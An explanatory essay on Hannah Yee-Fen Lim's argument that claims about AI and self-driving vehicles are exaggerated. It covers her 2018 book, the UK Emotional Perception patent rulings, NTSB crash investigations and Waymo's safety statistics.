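# Hannah Yee-Fen Lim on exaggerated claims about AI and self-driving vehicles

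## Who Hannah Yee-Fen Lim is and what she argues

Hannah Yee-Fen Lim is a legal scholar at Nanyang Business School, part of Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore. She has degrees in computer science and law, and writes about how the law should treat new technology, including artificial intelligence (AI). Her main work on AI is *Autonomous Vehicles and the Law*, a short book published in 2018. In it she argues that the press, manufacturers and many legal scholars have given an exaggerated picture of self-driving vehicles. She argues that these vehicles run on familiar kinds of computer programs with real limits, and that good regulation has to start from understanding those limits.

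Many lawyers and engineers disagree with Lim about what AI is, whether self-driving vehicles are safe enough, and whether exaggeration leads to bad law. They think that AI systems that learn from examples are something new, that self-driving vehicles could save a great many lives, and that existing law may not be able to handle either technology.

### The terms of the dispute

Programmers usually write out the steps a computer follows. In machine learning, they instead fit a program to examples, so that it finds patterns nobody wrote in by hand. To build software that recognises pedestrians, for instance, engineers collect many labelled pictures and let the program adjust itself until its answers match the labels. A neural network is a machine-learning program made of many simple calculations, and training sets the adjustable numbers inside them.

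With driver assistance, software steers or brakes, but a human driver must keep watching and remains responsible. A self-driving vehicle drives without human supervision, at least in some places or conditions. The difference matters a lot in court. Baker points out in *Defining Autonomous Vehicles* that criminal and civil law have continued to hold the driver responsible even as cars took over more of the driving, and that the law will have to decide whether a person who merely sits in the vehicle should escape liability.

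Even specialists blur the distinction between driver assistance and self-driving. Daniel Seng (2019), reviewing *Autonomous Vehicles and the Law* for the *Singapore Journal of Legal Studies*, mentioned the "retail availability of self-driving Tesla vehicles", but the Teslas then on sale had only driver assistance. In Reuters' *Lot of sci-fi smoke and mirrors* (2024), the American law professor Bryant Walker Smith said that self-driving vehicles were by then carrying real passengers on real roads, but that none of them were Teslas. Seng's error is small, but he made it while reviewing a book about exaggeration, and it is the kind of error Lim complains about.

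A capability claim is a public statement about what a system can do or how safe it is. Tesla has made many, which DSHR's Blog (2025) lists by date. In October 2016 the company promised that by the end of 2017 one of its cars would drive from Los Angeles to Times Square without a single touch. In March 2018 it forecast that self-driving would cover "essentially all modes of driving" by the end of 2019. In January 2022 it forecast that the software would be safer than a human within the year. Tesla's robotaxi service began in June 2025. Lim finished the research for her book in May 2018, so she was writing when forecasts like these were recent and nobody could yet check the later ones.

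### Career and advisory work

Lim earned a science degree from the University of Sydney in 1991, majoring in computer science. According to her *Curriculum Vitae* (2025), her final-year project applied AI to public transport. She wrote it in Prolog, a language in which the programmer states facts and logical rules and the computer draws conclusions from them. She then earned a law degree in 1993 and a research master's in law in 1998, both from Sydney. In between, she worked part-time as a software engineer in the law faculty and managed the law library's computer systems.

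She went on to teach law at the University of New South Wales and at Macquarie University, spent four years as a visiting professor at the National University of Singapore, and joined Nanyang Business School in 2011, where she is an associate professor. For most of that time she wrote about the internet, covering copyright, data protection, electronic signatures and property in virtual worlds. She later turned to AI, and from 2021 to 2023 she taught an undergraduate course on the law, technology and ethics of AI, with topics ranging from financial services to self-driving vehicles.

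Since May 2019, Lim has been a legal expert for the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts model commercial laws, on a project that includes AI and automated contracting. That month she spoke at UNCITRAL's workshop in Rome on "When things go wrong in AI-driven systems". In 2020 and 2021 she was an external reviewer of the World Health Organization's guidance on the ethics and governance of AI for health, which the organization's own expert group wrote.

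This background qualifies her well to correct lawyers on how programs work. She has less authority on how well a particular vehicle drives, since her publications are in law, ethics and public health and she has not built such systems. Neither of her advisory posts was about vehicles, so they don't amount to an endorsement of her views on them.

### The argument of the 2018 book

The academic publisher Edward Elgar released Lim's *Autonomous Vehicles and the Law* in December 2018. NTU's *Biography* of Lim calls it the world's first scholarly book on the technology of AI, self-driving vehicles and the law. Seng more carefully describes it as one of the first to set the subject squarely within tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Justice Andrew Phang, a judge of Singapore's highest court, launched the book in January 2019. NTU's *Assoc Prof Hannah Lim launches new book on Autonomous Vehicles*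 (2019) records that Lim then discussed it on a panel with the innovation chief of Singapore's Land Transport Authority and the head of a mobility company.

The best guide to its argument is a review by Veronika Žolnerčíková (2019), then a doctoral candidate in law at Masaryk University in Brno, who gives page references for each of Lim's main claims. Lim writes in the preface that exaggerations and misconceptions about self-driving vehicles appeared first in popular journalism, and that academic authors then took them up. She considers the public attention to the subject hype. Her remedy is to explain the technology so that people generally understand it before proposing how to regulate it.

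In the introduction, Lim adds her central thesis that self-driving vehicles are less safe than their manufacturers tend to claim and that much of the legal literature rests on misconceptions. The most important misconception, in her view, is that these vehicles are a brand-new technology. She argues that their functions fall within the well-known framework of computer programs, and that conventional cars already have some of the same features, which are limited in what they can do. In the conclusion, she considers her thesis confirmed because the technology was not yet ready for full operation and neither statistics nor science had proved that it would be safer than existing road traffic.

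These claims do not all depend on one another. We can infer little about a technology's safety from its familiarity; lifts run on familiar programs, and people trust them daily. Familiarity matters to Lim's argument because familiar programs have known weaknesses, which lawyers can learn about. On safety, she wrote that nobody had proved self-driving vehicles safer than human drivers. This is a weaker claim than saying that they are more dangerous, and better data could overturn it. Because she used literature published before 26 May 2018, it can also become outdated, unlike a claim about what computer programs are.

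According to the publisher's page for *Autonomous Vehicles and the Law*, Lim explains the hardware, the software and the pitfalls of machine learning before she turns to the law, and she intends the book for policy makers and practising lawyers as well as scholars. The legal part deals mainly with negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Courts judge a maker's or driver's conduct against a standard of care, the level of care the law demands. Lim argues that one can verify such a standard for physical parts like sensors, but that no such standards exist for software. She also covers product liability, under which a producer is liable for harm caused by a defective product, often without proof of carelessness, and she ends by calling for active regulation.

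Both reviewers thought the technical explanations were the strongest part. Žolnerčíková particularly praised the chapter that examines crashes from 2016 to 2018 one by one and assigns blame in each. Those crashes involved Tesla's Model S and Model X, which had driver assistance, and a vehicle that Uber was testing, so readers have to keep checking which kind of vehicle each crash is evidence about. Žolnerčíková was less happy with the legal chapters, where Lim moves from British, American and Australian law to German and European rules without explaining the choice, and leaves out recent European documents on liability.

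Seng's main objection was technical. He understood Lim to argue that a careful manufacturer should have more sensors, more detailed maps and more training data. But extra devices also add noise. Suppose one laser sensor detects something it cannot classify while the main sensor and the map show an empty road. Someone still has to decide in advance whether the car drives on, slows, stops or calls for its human driver, and a third sensor may only add another reading.

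### Where she has made the case

Lim has returned to the subject in talks, press comments and articles, though only the title is available for several of them.

- October 2017: "Can Machines Really think? Perspectives from a Computer Science-Trained Law Prof", a paper at the Future of Law Conference in Singapore. Her CV gives the title alone.
- July 2018: a paper on regulatory approaches to liability for self-driving vehicles, at an UNCITRAL conference in Singapore. Again there is only a title.
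- December 2018: *Autonomous Vehicles and the Law*, whose argument the two reviews describe.
- December 2020: "AI and the Law", in the newsletter of NISTH, NTU's institute for science, technology and society. NTU's *Publications* page for Lim lists it by title. In the same month she gave a talk called "Robots with AI and Robots without AI", also known by title.
- October 2024: comments to Reuters on Tesla's robotaxi, printed in her own words. She doubted that the car could sense its surroundings well enough to drive safely.
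- 2025: two articles in the *European Intellectual Property Review*. "AI and Computer Programs in UK Patent Law: A Messy Mix" appears in her CV by title. The second, *Complexities of AI and artificial neural networks in patent law decisions* (2025), has a public abstract, and her university published a summary, *When Courts Misunderstand AI in the Age of Neural Networks* (2025). Her complaint there is that the UK Court of Appeal misunderstood neural networks.

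The 2017 title is the least useful item on the list because it is a question, and only the word "really" hints at her answer. The reviews of the book are much better evidence of her view of what AI is, and the 2025 summary adds to them.

*A Legal Perspective on Three Misconceptions in Vehicle Automation*, a chapter by another lawyer, also corrects popular myths about what automated vehicles can do, how they will reach the roads and how they will connect to one another. Its method differs slightly from Lim's. After each myth, it gives the contrary view common among experts, then explains why that view is also incomplete.

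### The opposing position

The case against Lim starts from a real difference between learned programs and software in which a programmer specified each step. Engineers choose the examples and the training method, but nobody writes down the pattern that the program ends up using, and often nobody could. Lawyers put a version of this point to the UK Court of Appeal in 2024, arguing that a neural network's weights come from training and that such networks solve problems which people find hard to formulate fully. The court was not persuaded, as the law firm Bird & Bird reports in *AI Is Just a Computer Program After All*, but a ruling on patents does not settle the wider question. If a self-driving vehicle misjudges a situation, there may be no line of code that someone wrote carelessly, and a law that looks for carelessness may find nobody to blame. Lim titles her chapter on software "Difficult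 to verify standards of care", so she grants part of the problem.

On safety, Lim's opponents point out that software does not get tired, drunk or distracted, as human drivers do. In a 2017 article on privacy and liability, Collingwood counted it a major advantage of autonomous driving that traffic accidents "may be virtually eliminated", while accepting that people would still die in some. Seng lists other hoped-for benefits, such as lighter congestion and relief from a shortage of drivers. If the forecast about accidents is even partly right, waiting for proof will also lead to deaths, and a regulator who listens only to sceptics will make the opposite mistake to the one Lim fears. The expectation was common enough to appear in an endorsement of her own book, which the law professor Dan Hunter recommended as a guide to machines "which are about to transform our world".

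The legal argument is that AI's speed and autonomy strain rules made for people. SCL's review of *We, the Robots?* (2022), a book on regulating AI by the Singapore-based law professor Simon Chesterman, gives the example of the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes amid automated trading. Harm that fast may be over before anyone can notice or stop it. Chesterman asks how far existing legal tools can handle such problems and what else we need. John McDermid, Yan Jia and Ibrahim Habli are more cautious in *AI for Lawyers* (2024), asking in what way, "if any", private law needs updating.

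Both sides, then, want some change to the law. Lim wants regulators to act because the programs are limited and their makers exaggerate what they can do, while her opponents want them to act because the programs are new. These different reasons can lead to quite different rules.

### Doubt about claims, interest in the technology

The evidence suggests that Lim does not oppose self-driving vehicles. She has called for them to be regulated, which assumes that they will be on the roads. She also criticised Tesla's robotaxi for having only two seats, on the grounds that the people who need a door-to-door service are the elderly, the young and those who cannot use public transport. She therefore recognised that a better vehicle would help them.

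From 2022 to 2025 she was also a co-investigator on ATTAIN*SG, a project with a grant of about S$498,000 from AI Singapore, a national research programme. AI Singapore's page on the project describes a study of how public trust in the governance of AI encourages or hinders the acceptance of self-driving vehicles, drawing on communication research, social science, law and engineering. The description opens with regret that Singapore has yet to benefit widely from such vehicles. Her part in the project is therefore evidence, though weak, that she does not think the technology worthless.

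Trust has since become a practical question in Singapore. The transport company Grab has carried thousands of passengers on free public rides in autonomous shuttles in the district of Punggol, according to SUTD's *The free ride on an autonomous shuttle is not the point*. The taxi operator ComfortDelGro has followed with its own free service.

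## Whether AI is more than a computer program trained on data

Lim's statement that self-driving vehicles run on familiar computer programs is more accurate for some parts of their software than for others.

### From sensors to steering

Cameras record colour and shape, which a car needs to read a traffic light, but they are poor at measuring distance and work badly in glare and darkness. Radar sends out radio waves and times the echoes. It measures distance and speed well, even in rain, but gives only a rough outline of objects. Lidar works similarly, using laser pulses, and produces a precise cloud of points without colour. Many vehicles also carry a detailed map, so the software can compare the sensor readings with what should be there.

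All of this equipment produces numbers. A trained neural network takes them in and puts a label on each object. In the simplest design, it calculates a score for every category the engineers have defined, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of label i = exp(score i) / sum of exp(score) over all labels

These probabilities always add up to one. If a network has labels for cars, cyclists and pedestrians but none for a horse-drawn cart, it divides the full 100 per cent among those three labels rather than marking the cart as "unknown". Engineers can add a category for "other", but they then have to find examples for it.

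Other software predicts where each labelled object will go over the next few seconds. A planner scores the paths open to the car on expected collisions, broken traffic rules, delay and discomfort, and picks the path with the lowest score. A control program turns that path into steering and braking, and the cycle repeats many times a second.

The term "computer program" therefore covers different things. Engineers may have written the planner's rules line by line, but the software learned to tell a cyclist from a post through training. Lim's *Autonomous Vehicles and the Law* takes up this difference. According to Žolnerčíková's review, the book distinguishes automatic from autonomous functions and judges Germany's ethical guidelines for these vehicles by how much control a programmer can really have under different types of programming. Some developers have since trained networks to do much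 of the planning too, so even less of the software is written by hand.

### An object with an uncertain label

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a low, pale shape appears in its lane 40 metres ahead. The network gives a 97 per cent probability that it is a plastic bag and a 3 per cent probability that it is a crouching child. (These numbers are invented.) If the car starts braking gently now, it will stop after about 39 metres. If it waits another second for a better view, it will have to brake hard.

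The planner needs costs as well as probabilities. Suppose the engineers set the cost of hitting a child at 10,000, the cost of driving over a bag at zero, and the cost of braking unnecessarily at 20, because the car behind may hit this one. Driving on then has an expected cost of 0.03 × 10,000, or 300. Braking has an expected cost of 0.97 × 20, or about 19, so the car brakes. With these costs, it brakes whenever the probability of a child is above roughly one in 500.

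If the training pictures included thousands of children walking and standing but hardly any crouching, the network might give the same shape only a 0.1 per cent probability of being a child. The expected penalty would then be 10 for driving on and about 20 for braking, so the car would drive on. The sensors worked, the arithmetic was right and the engineers could defend the penalties they chose, but the probability was too low because nobody had collected enough pictures of crouching children.

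More pictures of crouching children would fix this fault, but they would not help the car handle a man carrying a large mirror across the road. Seng, citing the AI researcher Andrew Ng, writes of inherent limits on AI in open environments and of "corner cases", the rare situations that a system must handle in real time. There is no end to such situations on the street, and each appears rarely in the data. Engineers cannot solve this just by making the car more cautious, because a car that brakes at a one-in-a-million chance of danger will stop for every bag.

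### Why learned software is hard to verify

An inspector can check a lidar unit against a written requirement, such as detecting a dark object of a certain size at 100 metres, and can read a hand-written braking rule to work out what it does at each speed. Neither method works for a neural network that recognises pedestrians. Engineers used machine learning because nobody can write down exactly what a pedestrian looks like in every pose and light, so the inspector has no complete requirement to check against. Reading the network doesn't help either, because it may consist of millions of numbers, none of which stands for "crouching child".

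The remaining option is testing, which requires many examples. If a tester runs *n* independent examples with no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence. To show at that confidence that a network misses fewer than one crouching child in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 pictures of crouching children and no misses. Even then, the result covers only pictures like those in the test. If the engineers retrain the network to fix another fault, its parameters change and the tester has to start again.

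Lim's argument here is well supported. Žolnerčíková notes that Lim's chapter on software also deals with the burden of proof, and the example shows why that matters. Someone injured by the car would have to find a gap in a collection of pictures that the manufacturer holds.

Researchers are trying to read neural networks directly, but they disagree about how much they can read so far. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire, who helped establish the view of networks as black boxes, now considers most of their neurons readable. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputes this. The disagreement is about language models, but if Cammarata is right and the finding also applies to driving networks, investigators might one day trace why a network mistook a child for a bag. That would probably help more after a crash than before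 one, because reading a network would not reveal every situation its training missed.

### Three claims in "only statistics"

Sceptics often say that AI is "only statistics". They may mean that these systems consist of calculations fitted to data, that there are things they cannot do, or that the law should never treat one as an agent that acts on its own account. People can easily move from one of these claims to another without noticing. Lim's own term is "computer programs", and neither reviewer attributes the phrase "only statistics" to her. But she holds that the technology is both familiar and limited, so it matters for her argument whether what AI is made of tells us anything about what it can do.

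The policy institute Chatham House made all three claims together in 2023. It wrote that AI "is not actually intelligent", that it had imitated only narrow facets of human intelligence, and that AI systems can never be "held accountable" in the human sense. To its credit, it based the claim about ability mainly on observed failures, and it accepted that AI would someday succeed where it was then struggling. Part of its evidence was that nobody had yet deployed autonomous vehicles at scale, and evidence of that kind goes out of date.

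The claim about what AI is made of is correct as far as it goes, but it applies equally to a network that mislabels half the pictures it is shown and to one that hardly ever makes a mistake. It may also leave open whether a network is a "program", a question British courts have been considering since 2022.

### The Emotional Perception case

*Adjusting the hurdles*, by the patent attorneys Potter Clarkson, explains how the music recommender in the case works. The company Emotional Perception AI started with pairs of tracks that had written descriptions. Language software turned the descriptions into positions in a space of meanings, where a happy, exciting track lies far from a sad, relaxing one. A neural network placed the same tracks in a different space, according to measurable properties such as tempo and tone. Training adjusted the network until the distances in its space came close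 to the distances between the descriptions. The network could then use the sound alone to suggest music that would feel similar.

UK law does not allow patents for "programs for computers … as such", and the Intellectual Property Office rejected the application on that ground in June 2022. In November 2023 the High Court allowed the company's appeal, holding that a neural network is not a program for a computer, but the Court of Appeal restored the refusal in July 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Birss took the view that the network was a computer and that its weights, the network's adjustable numbers, were its program. Although training had produced the weights, he said that "How the program came into being is irrelevant", according to the law firm A&O Shearman.

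The later of Lim's two 2025 articles, *Complexities of AI and artificial neural networks in patent law decisions*, criticises this judgment. According to NTU's summary, she argues that a neural network cannot be a machine because it is a mathematical model, which processes nothing until someone runs it on hardware. She also argues that the weights are data, since they are values produced by a computation, whereas a program consists of instructions to a machine. In some hardware networks, resistors represent the weights, which makes them look even less like lines of code.

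The same disagreement reached the Supreme Court. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) describes one argument against the company, which was that people can move the weights from one computer to another and make each respond in a particular way, so the weights must be instructions to the computer. The Chartered Institute of Patent Attorneys (CIPA) and another intervener disagreed, submitting, much as Lim had, that the weights are not programs for a computer.

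The UK Supreme Court's decision in *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026) supported half of Lim's argument. According to Potter Clarkson, the judges unanimously held that a neural network is an abstract model, not hardware, and that the Court of Appeal had been "mistaken" to call it a computer. But they also held that a network is a program, because it is a set of instructions for manipulating data. They read "computer" broadly enough to include analogue and quantum machines.

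Two of Lim's supporting arguments fail under that ruling. The headnotes in IPPT's *Artificial Neural Networks are “programs for computers”* (2026) record that the court saw no reason to treat instructions created by a computer differently from those created by a person, and that a network remains a program even when its weights are fixed in hardware. The court was classifying the network as a whole, so Lim could still maintain that the weights alone are not a program, though that distinction seems unlikely to help a patent applicant.

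The company won its appeal anyway. The Supreme Court dropped the test that English courts had used for 20 years and adopted the European Patent Office's, which is very easy to pass because a claim that involves any hardware, however ordinary, is not a claim to a program "as such". The application went back to the Intellectual Property Office, where, according to the patent attorneys GJE, an examiner concluded in May 2026 that it lacked an inventive step. On 1 October a hearing officer refused it again on that ground, according to Digital Policy Alert. World IP Review's *UKIPO’s veto of Emotional Perception patent is ‘not good for the economy’* (2026) reports that the company's counsel blamed the office's "archaic thinking", while the hearing officer insisted that the reasoning followed the Supreme Court's.

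In 2018 Lim argued that self-driving functions belong to the familiar framework of computer programs, and the Supreme Court has now adopted a definition of "program" wide enough to include every neural network. Yet in 2025 she resisted calling the weights a program, and NTU's summary warns against courts treating AI inventions as "mere" computer programs. The two positions are compatible, because programmers have always distinguished instructions from data, and a network can be an ordinary program that reads a large file of numbers. But if the weights are data, most of what determines whether the car brakes for the crouching child lies outside the instructions, which is very close to what her opponents mean when they call learned software new.

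### Turing and Searle on what programs can do

We can't learn how well a network performs from a definition in patent law. The British mathematician Alan Turing wanted to settle such questions by looking at performance alone. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he set aside the question "Can machines think?" as too vague and proposed a game instead. A judge, who can't see the players and isn't told what they are made of, exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

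Turing also answered an early version of the objection that a machine is "only a program". Ada Lovelace wrote in the 1840s that a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied that machines often surprised him. He also suggested building a machine that learns, and predicted that its teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it. The engineers in the example above are in much the same position.

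The American philosopher John Searle gave the best-known opposing answer in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined himself shut in a room with a rule book, written in English, for handling Chinese characters. When people outside send in questions in Chinese, he follows the rules and sends back answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding any Chinese. A computer running the same rules has nothing he lacks, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Some critics answered that the whole room understands Chinese, even if the man inside does not. Searle replied that he could memorise the rule book, leave the room and still understand no Chinese. Others proposed putting the computer in a robot with a camera and moving parts. He answered that the camera would only supply more symbols.

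A self-driving vehicle is more or less that robot. Searle's argument still gives no reason to doubt that it can drive, because he grants from the outset that the answers are perfect. His conclusion is about understanding, and a pedestrian's safety depends mainly on whether the car brakes. A related but more practical worry, which Chatham House shared, is that systems without a grasp of concepts will fail in unfamiliar situations. That may well be right, but the evidence for it has to come from actual failures.

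### Evidence about ability

In July 2025, a Google DeepMind system did well at mathematical proof, once a natural example of something that statistics could never manage. It solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, which was enough for a gold medal. The system wrote its proofs in ordinary English, and the contest's own graders marked them.

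The failures that Chatham House collected in 2023 suggest the opposite. Language models that could write a passable school essay still made highly unpredictable errors, and machine-learning systems repeatedly performed worse in real conditions than in testing. Those models are long out of date, but any learned system can perform worse in use than it did in testing.

That gap is more relevant to driving than the medal is. A contestant can discard failed attempts and submit the proof that works, but a car approaching a child gets one attempt, so a system's worst performance matters most on the road.

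A chatbot's mistakes don't show how often self-driving vehicles crash. A chatbot answers questions and has neither lidar nor training for a particular vehicle. Chatham House warns that success in digital environments proves little about the physical world, and the same applies to failures in those environments.

The Olympiad system and the error-prone chatbots were all neural networks trained on data. "Only statistics" is equally true of all of them, so it cannot explain how they differ. Lim's doubts about self-driving vehicles therefore need to be supported by evidence about those vehicles.

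The claim about legal agency does not follow from what AI is made of either. A company consists of people and paperwork and cannot steer a car, yet the law lets it own property and makes it liable for its debts because that is useful. A horse can find its own way home, but its owner is liable for any damage it causes. Someone could consistently believe that AI is only statistics and still favour legal personality for robots, or expect robots to drive better than any human and still oppose it.

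## Whether self-driving vehicles are safe enough to deploy

Lim found in 2018 that neither statistics nor science showed self-driving vehicles to be safer than existing traffic. The vehicles had driven few miles by then, so her case relied heavily on the crashes in her book, which involved Teslas and an Uber test car. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, has published findings on several such crashes, but only one of its final reports came out before she finished her research.

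### Three Teslas and their drivers

In May 2016 a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph near Williston, Florida, when a lorry turned left across its path. The driver was using Autopilot, Tesla's name for a set of driver-assistance functions that control the car's speed and keep it in its lane. According to NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the car's data contain no sign that the software detected the lorry. The car didn't slow down or sound a warning. It went under the trailer, which sheared off the roof, and the driver died.

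Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of that trip and detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It warned him seven times to hold the wheel, six of them followed by a chime, but a brief touch was enough to reset the timer. Tesla's manual restricted automatic steering to roads with entry and exit ramps. This road wasn't one of them, but the software would have let him use automatic steering there at up to 90 mph.

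The NTSB blamed the crash on the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's overreliance on automation. It also said Autopilot's design had let him stop paying attention for long periods. Tesla then made Autopilot's warnings come sooner. In March 2019 another Tesla went under a trailer at Delray Beach, also in Florida, and its driver died. The NTSB reached almost the same findings, and criticised Tesla for failing to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for.

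In March 2018, in Mountain View, California, Autopilot steered a Tesla Model X out of its lane and into the paved wedge between a motorway and an exit. The car sped up to 71 mph before it hit the end of a concrete barrier, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tesla's Autopilot failed distracted driver, report says*. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* attributes the crash to the system's limitations and to a driver who was probably playing a game on his phone. His injuries were worse because an earlier crash had wrecked the cushion in front of the barrier and nobody had repaired it.

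These findings support Lim's view that the functions are limited and that people trust them too much. But all three cars needed a human to watch the road, and all three drivers had stopped watching, so the findings are evidence about driver assistance rather than full self-driving. They can even support the case for deploying self-driving vehicles, since one way to deal with inattentive drivers is to build a car that doesn't need their supervision.

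### The Uber test car at Tempe

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, is more relevant to this question. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. An operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash from the car's data.

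Radar detected a woman walking across the road 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software labelled her a vehicle. Over the next four seconds the label kept changing between vehicle, bicycle and "other". Each time it changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it repeatedly treated her as a new object that was standing still. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

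With 1.2 seconds left, the software predicted a collision. By then the car could avoid the woman only by braking harder than the engineers allowed. They were also worried about false alarms, so they had programmed the car to wait one second before reacting to any emergency, so that the system could check the hazard or the operator could step in. After that second, the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, because the engineers had not designed it to brake hard merely to make a crash less severe. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

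The car detected the pedestrian in time to stop. At 44 mph, and within the braking limits its engineers had set, it needed roughly 40 metres to stop, and it was still 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact. The board found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, with Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving.

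The Tempe crash supports Lim better than the Tesla crashes do. The system reported no sensor faults, and the problem was in the software, where she said standards of care were missing. The crash also fits her claim that these vehicles run on familiar programs with familiar weaknesses. Discarding an object's history when its label changes and adding a one-second delay without thinking it through are ordinary programming mistakes. But an inspector could have found both mistakes by reading the design. The part of the software that learns from examples, which Lim considered hardest to verify, produced the unstable labels, but a better-designed program could have handled them.

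The board does not assign fault, so its findings cannot confirm Lim's verdicts on who breached the standard of care in each crash. We also cannot work out from a handful of crashes how often self-driving vehicles crash. Human drivers in the United States killed 32,719 people in 2013, over nearly three trillion miles. To compare self-driving vehicles with human drivers, we need to know how far the self-driving vehicles have driven.

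### How many miles a proof needs

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, worked out how many miles would be enough. The American death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. If *F* is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that a fleet is no worse than human drivers, we need a deathless run so long that a fleet with the human rate would manage it only 5 per cent of the time:

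(1 − *F*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*)

If *F* is 0.0000000109, *n* is about 275 million miles. The 3/*n* rule for the pictures of crouching children comes from the same calculation. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles, and would have to do so without killing anyone. If they killed one person, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

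Measuring the death rate is harder still. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles and kill 96 people before its death rate could be estimated to within 20 per cent. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), an engineering paper, objects that estimates in the billions rely on the bell-shaped normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, because that calculation doesn't use the normal distribution.

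A fleet's injury rate can be tested much sooner than its death rate because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. Police recorded 77 injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet that injured nobody would need to drive only about 3.9 million miles to show that it was no worse than human drivers. Real fleets do injure people, so they need more miles, but the distance is still feasible.

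In 2018, self-driving vehicles had hardly driven enough miles to show whether they were safer than human drivers. Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015, with trained drivers ready to take over, and researchers who compared them with human drivers could draw no conclusion about injuries or deaths. Lim was right that the statistics did not show self-driving vehicles to be safer. But Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives could not cover enough miles to prove safety before the cars went on sale, so a regulator who made that proof a condition of approval would be requiring evidence that only deployment can produce.

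### Waymo's record

Google's project became Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes a regularly updated comparison with human drivers in the same places. The comparison includes every crash that injured someone, inside or outside the taxi, regardless of who was at fault.

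Waymo's cars were in about 183 such crashes, where human drivers covering the same distance would have had about 1,024. That is a reduction of 82 per cent. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the figures are about three and 58, a reduction of 95 per cent. The size of the effect depends on the type of crash:

| Crashes with an injury | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
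|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The smallest improvement is in rear-end crashes, perhaps because even a perfect driver can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

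Waymo's own staff did this work, which is a reason for caution. However, they use crash reports that the company must file with the federal government, and they publish the data for others to check. Their methods have also passed peer review. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), all at Waymo, made an early comparison at 7.14 million miles and found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles. The rate is now 0.67, but the earlier figure is based on only about three crashes, far too few to establish a trend.

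A larger study, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles. Based on that study, Waymo reported 92 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 82 per cent fewer with cyclists and 96 per cent fewer at intersections. The distance has since grown almost fivefold and those percentages have barely changed, so the results were probably not due to luck.

The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare insurance claims for Waymo's cars and human-driven cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 92 per cent fewer claims for bodily injury than human-driven cars. They still led to 90 per cent fewer when compared only with recent human-driven models, which have better safety equipment, so the newness of Waymo's cars explains very little of the difference.

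### What the comparison leaves out

How much safer Waymo's taxis appear depends heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo's researchers start from police records for the same counties, leave out motorways, and give more weight to the districts where the taxis drive most. They then raise the number of injury crashes because, by a federal estimate, people fail to report 32 per cent of them to the police. Without that last adjustment, the human rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage shrinks from 82 to about 74 per cent. The choice of city matters more. Waymo's advantage is 90 per cent in San Francisco, where the human rate is very high, and 65 per cent in Los Angeles.

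Other gaps in the data are harder to fill. None of the five areas gets much snow, the benchmark does not account for the time of day, and motorway driving is excluded. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The results combine old and new software, so they reflect the fleet's past performance better than that of its latest update. Remote staff can advise a car that meets something unusual, so the results reflect the combined performance of the cars and their support staff.

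It is still unclear whether Waymo's vehicles reduce deaths. Waymo's total is now just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their calculation assumes no deaths, and Waymo does not report deaths separately from serious injuries. At the old national rate, we would expect only about three deaths over that distance. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles for a firm conclusion, and points to a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. That is encouraging, but the result depends on how accurately the simulation models what everyone else would have done.

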